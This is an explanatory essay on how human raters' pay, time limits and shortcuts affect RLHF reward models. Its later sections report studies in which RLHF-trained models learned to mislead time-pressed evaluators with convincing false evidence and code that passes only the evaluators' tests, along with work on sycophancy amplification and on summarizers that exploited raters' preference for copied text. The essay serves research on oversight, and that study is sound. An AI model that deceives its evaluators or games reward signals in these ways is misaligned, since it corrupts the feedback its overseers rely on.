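Vendors can make better use of a few reviewers by assigning them doubtful cases. Scale AI's own staff audited raters near its cutoff to see whether the system was removing good raters or keeping bad ones. Every day, its raters also relabeled a sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled, and a fall in agreement set off an alert.

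### Tying pay to the quality score

Both 2025 papers model rating as a contract between a company and a rater whose effort the company can't see. The company offers a payment rule based on n checked comparisons. The rater decides whether to accept, then chooses how careful to be, knowing that more care takes more effort. Raters also dislike unpredictable pay, so a noisy quality score makes the contract more expensive for the company.

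The researchers compare this outcome with an ideal one in which the company can see exactly how careful the rater is. They ask how quickly the company's loss, relative to that ideal, shrinks as it checks more comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that it depends on the form of payment:

| Payment rule | The company's loss is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark | 1/√(n log n) |
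| Pay that rises steadily with the score | 1/n |

Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42 percent of its original size under the bonus and to 25 percent under steadily rising pay. No contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than steadily rising pay does. Liu, Cai and colleagues showed that the bonus achieves the same rate as before for a broader class of quality scores, including scores based on gold questions.

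The bonus does worse because raters can adjust their effort. As the test becomes more precise, a rater can work just hard enough to score slightly above the pass mark and still be fairly sure of getting the bonus. When every extra point earns more money, the rater has no such mark to aim for.

These formulas describe what happens when n is large and leave out constants, so a vendor can't use them to work out which rule costs less with 20 checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* also assumes that each rater labels a fixed number of comparisons. Raters in its model can save effort by being careless, but they can't use the saved time to complete more paid tasks, which is how the quick rater earns an extra $21 an hour. A vendor that pays per task would therefore need stronger incentives for quality than the model implies.

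### When agreement misleads

Vendors often give two raters the same comparison and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. This exposes guessing, since two raters who choose at random agree only half the time. But raters who use the same shortcut can agree more often than careful raters, and so appear to do better work.

A vendor that pays raters for agreeing with each other can reward the less accurate ones. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 out of 100 comparisons. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree on all 100 but are right on only 70. Two careful raters who are each right 90 percent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

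Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on two of their tasks, in which people chose the best of four options.

| Who made the two choices | Most positive continuation | Best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the researchers. Raters who shared a shortcut would produce this pattern, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some mainly checked whether a summary copied the original text. The evidence is modest. The 38 percent figure for summaries has a margin of five points either way, and on positive continuations raters agreed with the researchers more often than with one another. Raters may also have honestly disagreed with the researchers about what makes a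 good summary.

Agreement rates are also hard to compare between projects, because they depend on the number of options. A simple correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

For two researchers choosing among four summaries, this gives (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.48. The 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's raters, who compared pairs, comes to about 0.45. The uncorrected rates differ by almost 12 points, but the two groups agreed about equally well after correcting for chance. The correction removes only chance agreement, so the two raters who always pick the longer answer still score a perfect 1.

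GlobalLogic required raters who disagreed about a task to hold a consensus meeting, one of its workers told Bansal. She said "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers." Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway a group's decision. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

A meeting can improve the labels if the rater with the better evidence prevails. The two careful raters in the example disagree on 18 of the 100 comparisons, and one of them is right each time. If that rater always prevails, the pair ends up with 99 correct labels. If the more forceful rater prevails and is right half the time, the pair gets 90, no more than either would have achieved alone, although the vendor has paid for two raters and a meeting. The final record shows complete agreement in both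 cases.

When two raters meet to resolve a disagreement, the vendor can keep both original labels and record why a rater changed one. Finding a relevant statute, for example, is a good reason. If the same rater's label is adopted in nearly every meeting without that rater citing a source, the vendor should probably go back to the original labels.

### Time tracking and output targets

Scale AI also set up alerts for when time per task, output or agreement left its expected range. Time per task helped reveal that raters were picking the longest option, but a rater who takes unusually long might be careful, confused or away from the desk. Raters can also distort the records, as Mercor's workers did when they switched off the tracker and worked for free.

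An output target uses the same records but penalizes only slow work. Managers first told Jackson-Artis not to worry about time, because quality mattered more than quantity. Within days, she said, team leaders were asking why a task had taken her an hour. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was "putting out there". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

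This is one person's account, and some of her work was editing rather than rating. But it shows how a rater can be told to hurry without the instruction appearing in any guideline the developer sees.

Targets can undermine gold questions because a vendor counts every task but checks only a few. A vendor that enforced both a target of 96 comparisons a day and its gold-question rule would discipline the careful rater first, because that rater would miss the target on the first day. The quick rater would meet the target every day and wouldn't reach 20 gold questions until the fifth day.

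A uniform target also penalizes people who work more slowly for other reasons. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 34 percent of respondents reported having a disability, but only three of the 42 people who answered a question about workplace accommodations had any accommodations. The survey doesn't show how many respondents needed more time.

A vendor could avoid the conflict by basing its target on the pace of raters who pass gold questions with hidden errors. If those raters average 12 minutes per comparison, the target should be about five comparisons an hour, with more time for long answers. The vendor could then review unusually fast raters as well as unusually slow ones.

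### Raters who cheat or use chatbots

Some raters have a chatbot do part of the work, as the retail expert at Mercor did when her time target shrank. International Business Times reported that OpenAI contractors were fired for using AI on ChatGPT training work. These cases don't show how common the practice is.

Evidence of fraud on vendor platforms is often just as hard to interpret. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and said that people "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about not getting paid. But Outlier suspended the worker in India who told AlgorithmWatch he had spent three days comparing answers, and it did not answer the reporters' specific questions when it replied to them. So outsiders can't tell how many suspended raters cheated and how many the company removed by mistake.

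Chatbot use is difficult to catch with the usual controls. If ten raters paste their comparisons into the same chatbot, they will agree almost perfectly even if it picks the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. They would also pass most gold questions that a vendor had selected with a similar model. The table shows how four kinds of raters would probably fare.

| Rater | Obvious gold questions | Gold questions with hidden errors | Repeated tasks | Agreement with similar raters | Time |
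|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the facts | Passes | Usually passes | Mostly consistent | High | Slow |
| Guesses | Fails about half | Fails about half | Inconsistent | About 50% | Fast |
| Picks the longer answer | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Consistent | Very high | Fast |
| Copies a chatbot | Passes | Depends on the chatbot | Mostly consistent | Very high | Fast, unless the rater waits before submitting |

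To catch raters who copy from chatbots, a vendor can run possible gold questions through the leading chatbots and keep some that the chatbots get wrong. A rater who gives the same wrong answers as one chatbot on several of these questions may be copying it. The vendor should still ask the rater for an explanation before withholding pay, because the same citation can mislead both people and chatbots.

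As chatbots improve, vendors will find fewer questions of this kind. But developers pay human raters mainly to catch the cases where a chatbot is wrong. If they were satisfied with the chatbot's choices, they could run it themselves for much less than $3 a comparison. When raters copy the chatbot's answers, developers lose the labels that would have corrected its mistakes.

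## Finding out what raters can verify in the time given

Gold questions and repeated tasks can expose careless raters, but they don't show whether a careful rater could have found an error before the timer ran out. A developer can test this by planting errors in answers and counting the errors that raters catch at different time limits.

### Visible and hidden qualities

As the Ohio deposit question shows, raters can see a response's length and tone at a glance but have to look up its facts. Omissions can be even harder to catch, because nothing on the screen shows that something is missing.

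| Quality | What the rater has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | Look at the page | Answer B on the Ohio deposit has three paragraphs |
| Tone and fluency | Read a few sentences | The answer sounds patronizing |
| Refusal | Read the first line | "I can't help with that" |
| Fact | Look it up | The limit is 30 days, not 45 |
| Source | Open it and find the passage | The cited section doesn't mention 45 days |
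| Code | Run it on difficult inputs | The program fails on an empty list |
| Long argument | Follow every step | The conclusion needs a premise that the text never supports |
| Omission | Know what a full answer contains | The answer leaves out an exception |

Whether an error is hidden also depends on the rater and the task. An Ohio housing lawyer might see immediately that 45 days is wrong, and any rater might too if the statute appeared beside the answer.

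*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) found that some factual errors are much harder to spot than others. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test compared summaries with their source texts for about $12 an hour. They agreed moderately well on whether a summary contained information from outside the source (0.56 after correction for chance), but much less on whether it misstated information in the source (0.19). A rater can spot an invented name because it appears nowhere in the source, but has to reread the right sentence to notice that a summary has swapped the buyer and the seller.

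### Planting errors and varying the time

Suppose a developer has 200 answers that experts have verified. It makes a second version of each, with one planted error, and shows each rater only one of the two versions. It assigns time limits at random and asks raters to mark every answer as correct or wrong. The correct versions are necessary because a rater who marked everything wrong would catch every error. The developer then calculates

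catch rate = wrong answers marked wrong / wrong answers shown

false-alarm rate = correct answers marked wrong / correct answers shown

If half the answers shown are wrong, then

accuracy = 0.5 + (catch rate − false-alarm rate)/2

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Time limit | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 35% | 15% | 60% |
| 6 minutes | 60% | 20% | 70% |
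| 12 minutes | 75% | 20% | 77.5% |
| None | 80% | 25% | 77.5% |

Raters with no time limit catch more errors than those with 12 minutes, but they also reject more correct answers, so they are no more accurate overall. This developer has a good reason to extend a six-minute timer to 12 minutes but little reason to go further. It would need about 170 judgments of wrong answers at each time limit to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 40 percent from one of 55 percent, and more if each rater makes many of those judgments.

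Preference comparisons need another measure, because a rater can notice an error and still prefer the answer that contains it. The developer can show raters an answer with and without a planted error, each time beside the same alternative. If raters choose the answer 60 percent of the time without the error and 55 percent with it, the error lowered that share by only five points. If the share among experts with unlimited time drops from 60 percent to 10, the raters' share should have fallen by 50 points.

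A developer can take some of the errors from the datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), where experts have already marked them. Either way, the developer should include some errors that models made on their own, since these may be harder to spot than planted ones. Apart from the time limit, raters should work under their usual pay and output targets, or the catch rates may not apply to ordinary work.

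### Catching errors in three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's output under a deadline, before and after the model's RLHF training. Small models with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long passages and wrote programs.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need almost 16 minutes to finish a passage of that length, and could read less than a fifth of it in three.

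Each judgment paid $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, or $30 to $60 an hour for someone who used the full time. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests. They earned $9 for a correct decision made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs caught, before RLHF | After | Evaluators' overall error rate, before | After |
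|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading: a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, yet evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

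The evaluators seem to have worked as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. But the trained models made errors that were harder to find. The reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. In one case, the trained programming model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's code.

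Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They describe their own evidence as "not comprehensive" in a version posted on the forum LessWrong.

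We therefore don't know how much normal training would reduce the share of errors that evaluators catch. But the criticism concerns the training, and evaluators had already misjudged 31 to 43 percent of outputs before it began. Those earlier error rates are probably more useful for setting a time limit. Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator the same time limit on a given task, so their experiment can't show how much extra time would have helped.

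### Errors in confident answers

An answer's style can also make raters less likely to notice its errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had Prolific workers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, mostly written by AI models. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Workers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Refusals lowered the quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

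As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked such answers as factually wrong more often, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make a statement false. They may have formed a bad impression of the whole answer and assumed its facts were wrong too.

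In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either confidently or hesitantly, without telling the workers. They checked some of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the workers'. Workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They marked more errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers.

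These "expert" labels came from people who knew the hypothesis, and the models are now several generations old. The study also didn't vary how much time workers had, so it can't show whether more time would have made them less swayed by confidence.

More recent work suggests the problem persists. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes. They also reported being overwhelmed by the work, which may have made them rely on these cues more. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people asked to decide whether a model's output was correct generally agreed with it. That experiment varied output length, but longer outputs also took longer to read, so it can't separate the effects of length, time and fatigue.

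### Whether more time helps

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had. Those with sufficient time were better at judging whether a source was relevant and trustworthy, and which side it supported. A rater who checks a citation makes similar judgments, although the study's task was not a preference comparison.

A Google DeepMind study of fact-checking also suggests, though less directly, that more time helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked Prolific workers to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Without AI help, raters in the first round took about 2.4 minutes per sentence and were right 75.1 percent of the time. Unassisted raters in a later round were right 82.7 percent of the time.

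Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but raters in the later round also spent almost twice as long on each sentence, averaging about 4.6 minutes across four experiments, some of which included AI help. Practice and extra time may both have contributed, and the study can't separate their effects. In both rounds, the average time per sentence exceeded the two minutes per claim used earlier to estimate how much raters can check before a timer runs out, although a sentence can contain several claims.

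Extra time seems to help much less when raters don't know the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave non-experts difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75 percent of the questions.

In the first study, 192 people spent a median of about seven minutes per question, mostly questioning the model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored higher by simply accepting the model's answers.

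The second study allowed much more time, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Those who received only the model's answer and argument were right 74 percent of the time, no more often than if they had accepted the model's answers.

The freelancers became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. Because the model was right three times out of four, their added confidence raised the average probability they gave to the correct answer. A developer that measured only their confidence, or only the average probability, could conclude that the research had made them good at finding errors.

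Higher pay didn't clearly improve accuracy either. Recchia and colleagues offered a second wave of freelancers an extra $15 for each correct answer, almost doubling the pay for one. Without AI research guidance, accuracy was 74 percent in both waves. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also changed the instructions between waves and didn't assign freelancers to waves at random. But it fits Ho and colleagues' finding that bonuses help only when more effort can improve the work.

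In the first study, telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. They could earn it only if the model they had questioned became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their strategy, and nobody's strategy achieved that. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a simple bonus for accuracy.

If raters catch no more errors on surgical questions in 20 minutes than in ten, the developer needs either raters who know surgery or better source material. A rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects leaves those questions with people who may not be able to answer them however long they have.

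### When a quick judgment is enough

There is little reason to pay raters to spend long judging tone, readability or obvious refusals. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators as they judged 100 items in each of two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The median judgment took 47 or 48 seconds, depending on the dataset. Explaining the judgment aloud afterward took a median of 3.5 to 4.7 minutes.

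At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 190 words in 48 seconds. That is enough time to tell whether a short answer is rude or confusing, but not to look up a statute. The recorded times may leave out some checking, because the researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds, and a rater reading a page in another browser tab might have appeared idle.

Raters can agree less on a task that takes them longer. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters at Google chose the best of five summaries. They were paid a daily rate regardless of how much they finished. The researchers then gave them a tool for highlighting words and asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. The new task took longer, and average chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

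This result shows why a developer shouldn't treat time spent as a measure of quality. It doesn't show that time made the raters worse, since the task was harder and the tool was unfamiliar. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 documents. All six raters called the highlighting useful, but one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspected that raters may praise a tool to protect their jobs.

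Raters also have no settled preference on some questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally called one answer only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points.

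Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give a rating without having a real opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A rater with no firm view on whether a joke is offensive may invent one, and could use another ten minutes to justify it more elaborately. The Ohio deposit question is different because the state code settles it.

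Response times may not show how firm a preference is, either. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested them for this purpose, but they were difficult to use on MultiPref, a dataset of preference comparisons, probably because its rating procedure was complicated. Agreement between annotators worked much better.

### What search results, experts and AI critiques add

Search results helped raters in the DeepMind study, as long as the raters did not also see the AI assistant's conclusions. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of raters. The table gives the results for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

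| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Quotations helped raters when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped even more when it was right, but raters also accepted its mistakes. Across the 280 sentences, only search results with quotations produced a significant improvement.

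On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, well ahead of the human raters. The best results came from accepting its answer when it was confident and sending the other 280 sentences to people. Using the majority vote of several unassisted raters on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and showing the raters quotations raised it to 91.3 percent. The answer key came from other human raters, so some of the remaining errors could be mistakes in the key.

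In the later round, when unassisted raters had become more accurate, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than raters who had no help. A developer therefore can't test an aid once and assume it will keep working.

Access to a chatbot can also make people worse at judging sources. In the 2026 experiment that varied time, people with sufficient time and no chatbot scored 44.3 percent on judging whether sources were trustworthy, while those who could use one throughout scored 34.0 percent. The difference was modest and the researchers urged caution, but they suspected that chatbot users had paid less attention to the sources.

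AI critiques have a similar trade-off. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters who were shown a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws than raters working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50 percent more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model's critiques. Relying on the critiques is efficient, but raters may stop looking for errors the model missed, or accept criticisms that are wrong. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find mistakes, did better than individual people, but a person working with it could not do better than CriticGPT alone.

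Raters can also judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), this reduced the time for each English exam question from about 22 minutes to 15. On math questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, a small AI model had answered 46 percent correctly. People judging critiques were right 53 percent of the time, and people judging critiques of critiques were right 56 percent of the time.

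Recchia and colleagues showed people the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In the second study, one group got a list of things to research, written by the model whose answer it was checking. That group was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the group without a list.

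There is little evidence on expert raters. Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors than their crowdworkers did, but they were checking answers for their own study. In Recchia and colleagues' research, freelancers with medical or legal experience did not do significantly better. However, the researchers recorded experience only as yes or no, and a medical background would presumably help only with the surgical questions.

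A developer could compare specialists with generalists by giving both groups the same planted errors and the same time limits. It should report the results by subject, because a cardiologist may spot a wrong dose in seconds and still miss the 45 days in answer B.

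## Tracing how hurried ratings affect the reward model

When raters run out of time to check the deadline in answer B, some guess and others choose B because it looks better researched. Both habits produce wrong labels. Guesses mostly cancel out over many comparisons, as with Google's aggregate scores, but a preference for citations that many raters share remains in the data the reward model learns from.

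### When raters guess

Suppose raters guess on a share e of comparisons and otherwise choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Then

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − e) × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + e/2

The table applies this to a pair where careful raters prefer A 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.

| Share of labels that are guesses | Comparisons A wins | Score gap the reward model learns |
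|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 52% | 0.09 |

A stays ahead even when nine in ten labels are guesses. But if half are guesses, the developer needs nearly five times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

Smaller gaps also weaken RLHF, because the penalty β is then larger relative to the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A developer whose score gaps have halved can therefore compensate by halving β. This correction is only approximate, because guessing shrinks large gaps by a larger fraction than small ones. If 30 percent of ratings are guesses, a gap of 1 shrinks by a third and a gap of 3 by half.

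In principle, a reward model can average out its raters' random mistakes and be right more often than any of them. The best test of this is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained reward models at OpenAI on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. The larger reward model only matched a typical rater. It made the same choice as a researcher 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for individual raters and 84.4 percent for the majority of a group of raters.

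Stiennon and colleagues also tried discarding the labels that raters were least confident about, and the labels from raters who often disagreed with the researchers. Neither step helped, and filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. This is consistent with random errors, since a noisy label still carries some information. But the researchers had already trained these raters and dismissed the weakest, so the result may not hold for a pool where many raters cheat.

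Guessing can still seriously distort a reward model if raters guess mostly on hard comparisons. Suppose careful raters prefer a correct answer to an otherwise identical wrong one 77 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.2 in reward score, and a polished answer to an otherwise identical plain one 73 percent of the time, a gap of 1. Under a short timer, they guess on 60 percent of the accuracy comparisons but only 10 percent of the polish comparisons. The gaps shrink to 0.44 for accuracy and 0.89 for polish. A reward model that adds these gaps will score a polished wrong answer 0.45 above a plain correct one, although careful raters would put it 0.2 below. Direct comparisons between the two kinds of answer would correct this if the developer collected enough of them.

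### When raters share a shortcut

Now suppose that nobody guesses. Raters compare answer A on the Ohio deposit, which is plain and correct, with answer B, which is polished and wrong. Those who spot the error choose A 95 percent of the time. Those who miss it choose A only 20 percent of the time, because B looks more thorough. If s is the share of raters who spot the error, then

share of comparisons A wins = 0.95s + 0.20(1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.75s

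If 30 percent of raters spot the error, A wins 42.5 percent of comparisons and the reward model learns to score B higher. If 60 percent spot it, A wins 65 percent and the reward model correctly learns to score A higher, as it does whenever more than 40 percent of raters spot the error.

Below that threshold, collecting more labels makes the result worse, because A becomes less likely to win. If 30 percent of raters spot the error, A would still win a majority of 20 comparisons by luck about 18 percent of the time, but a majority of 100 only about 5 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,000 almost never. Having several raters vote doesn't help either, since voting favors whichever answer most of them already prefer.

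The threshold depends on how attractive the wrong answer is. If m is the share of raters who choose A despite missing the error, then

threshold = (0.5 − m)/(0.95 − m)

If B is so impressive that only 10 percent of the raters who miss its error choose A, 47 percent of all raters have to spot the error to produce the right order. If 40 percent of those who miss it choose A, 18 percent is enough. If those who miss it split evenly, as if guessing, any share of raters who spot it is enough.

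Lengthening the timer could easily move raters' catch rate from below 40 percent to above it. In the invented timing test described earlier, 35 percent of raters spot an error in three minutes and 60 percent in six. A would then win 46 percent of comparisons under the shorter timer and 65 percent under the longer one. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment caught between 30 and 70 percent of wrong outputs, so real catch rates can fall on either side of 40 percent.

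Even above the threshold, the reward model may learn the wrong lesson, because it can only use differences it can detect. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred an accurate summary to one that swapped the people's roles about 97 percent of the time, but it could compare both with the original post. If a short answer beats a long one with a citation, a reward model that hasn't learned the Ohio code could simply learn to prefer short answers. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different scoring rules can fit the same preference data equally well, however much data there is. To rule out the wrong rules, a developer needs pairs in which the short answer is wrong as well as pairs in which it is right.

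### How training amplifies a small bias

A chatbot trained on the reward model's scores can favor B much more strongly than the raters did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this mathematically for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with a user who is wrong. It shows that training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring ones. With light training, the condition is simply that agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

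The same mathematics applies to the deposit question. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

odds of B after training = odds of B before training × e^((r(B) − r(A))/β)

The table assumes that the chatbot initially writes A and B equally often and that β is 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles.

| Raters who spot the error | Comparisons A wins | A's score minus B's | How often the trained chatbot writes A |
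|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 60% | 65% | 0.62 | More than 99% |

When the share of raters who spot the error falls from 50 to 30 percent, the chatbot goes from almost always giving the right deadline to almost always giving the wrong one. The change would probably be less extreme in practice, because training usually stops short of this optimum and a real chatbot can write far more than two answers.

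The result also depends on how often the chatbot initially wrote B. If it did so in only 1 in 1,000 answers, the same bias would raise that to about 20 in 1,000. Hurried ratings therefore do the most harm on questions where the chatbot's answers already vary.

Shapira and colleagues checked their analysis in computational experiments. Higher scores for agreement were common and shifted the model's behavior in every setup they tried. A developer can avoid this amplification by using ratings only to evaluate models, as Google says it does.

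### OpenAI's copying summarizers

The best-documented case of a model learning what looks like a rater shortcut comes from OpenAI's 2019 work with Scale AI. Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for a useful, accurate summary that made sense on its own and to mark it down for information that wasn't in the original text, but there was no instruction about copying.

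The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, and raters loved the results.

| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Raters preferred its summary to one written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred the text's first three sentences to a summary written by a person | 97% | 89% |
| Raters preferred the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary | 55% | 60% |

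Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of its summaries of news articles, and found 26 and 29 accurate, respectively. They also trained a version that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. It copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 30 percent on news. But only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate, so raters who cared about accuracy had good reason to prefer the model that copied more.

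But that doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, which let them work fast. Continuous labeling made this hard to catch during training.

The researchers don't state how Scale AI paid the raters, but in another part of the same collaboration, people who always picked the longest option earned far more than honest raters, which suggests that working fast paid well. No one has shown that the summary raters used this strategy or that a timer led them to it.

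The 96 percent figure also shows how an evaluation can miss a shortcut. The people who judged the finished model came from the same Scale AI workforce that supplied its training labels. If both groups preferred copied text, that preference would have shaped the model and then inflated its score. Ziegler and colleagues warn about this. An auditor should recruit judges from outside the training pool and give them more time and access to sources.

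### What OpenAI changed in 2020

OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the next project that the 2019 raters had often given high marks to summaries the researchers considered average. For that project, it hired about 80 contractors and changed nearly everything about how they worked.

| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| When raters worked | Mostly while the model trained | In large batches between rounds of training |
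| Pay | Not stated | Hourly, regardless of output |
| Contact with researchers | Instructions and about 100 examples, sent to Scale AI | Paid training, feedback, a shared chat room, office hours and video calls |
| Task | Pick the best of four summaries | Write what each of two summaries seems to mean, then read the post and choose |
| Model | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | Newer models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion, first trained on human-written summaries |
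| Rater–researcher agreement, corrected for chance | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among researchers, corrected for chance | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The last two rows show the reported agreement on Reddit summaries, corrected for chance as before. Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the task was probably no easier for them in 2020. Raters agreed with the researchers much more in 2020 than in the earlier project.

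The improvement is large whichever figures are used, but its exact size is uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues give a higher agreement rate in another passage, which would make the 2019 figure 0.28. The 2020 figure comes from one subset of comparisons, and the average across all the training data was 0.46.

Hourly pay, which meant raters no longer earned more by rushing, may have contributed, but the project can't show how much because raters also had better instructions, more feedback and someone to ask. Some time pressure also remained, since OpenAI kept only raters who met a minimum standard for speed as well as agreement. To isolate the effect of pay, OpenAI would have had to keep some contractors on per-task pay and treat them the same in every other way.

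The cause of the decline in copying is just as hard to identify. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording overlapped with the original post. Training on raters' choices lowered the overlap from 49 to 46 percent for the larger model but raised it from 49 to 53 percent for the smaller one. Both models had first learned from human-written summaries, and in 2019 that step alone was associated with much less copying.

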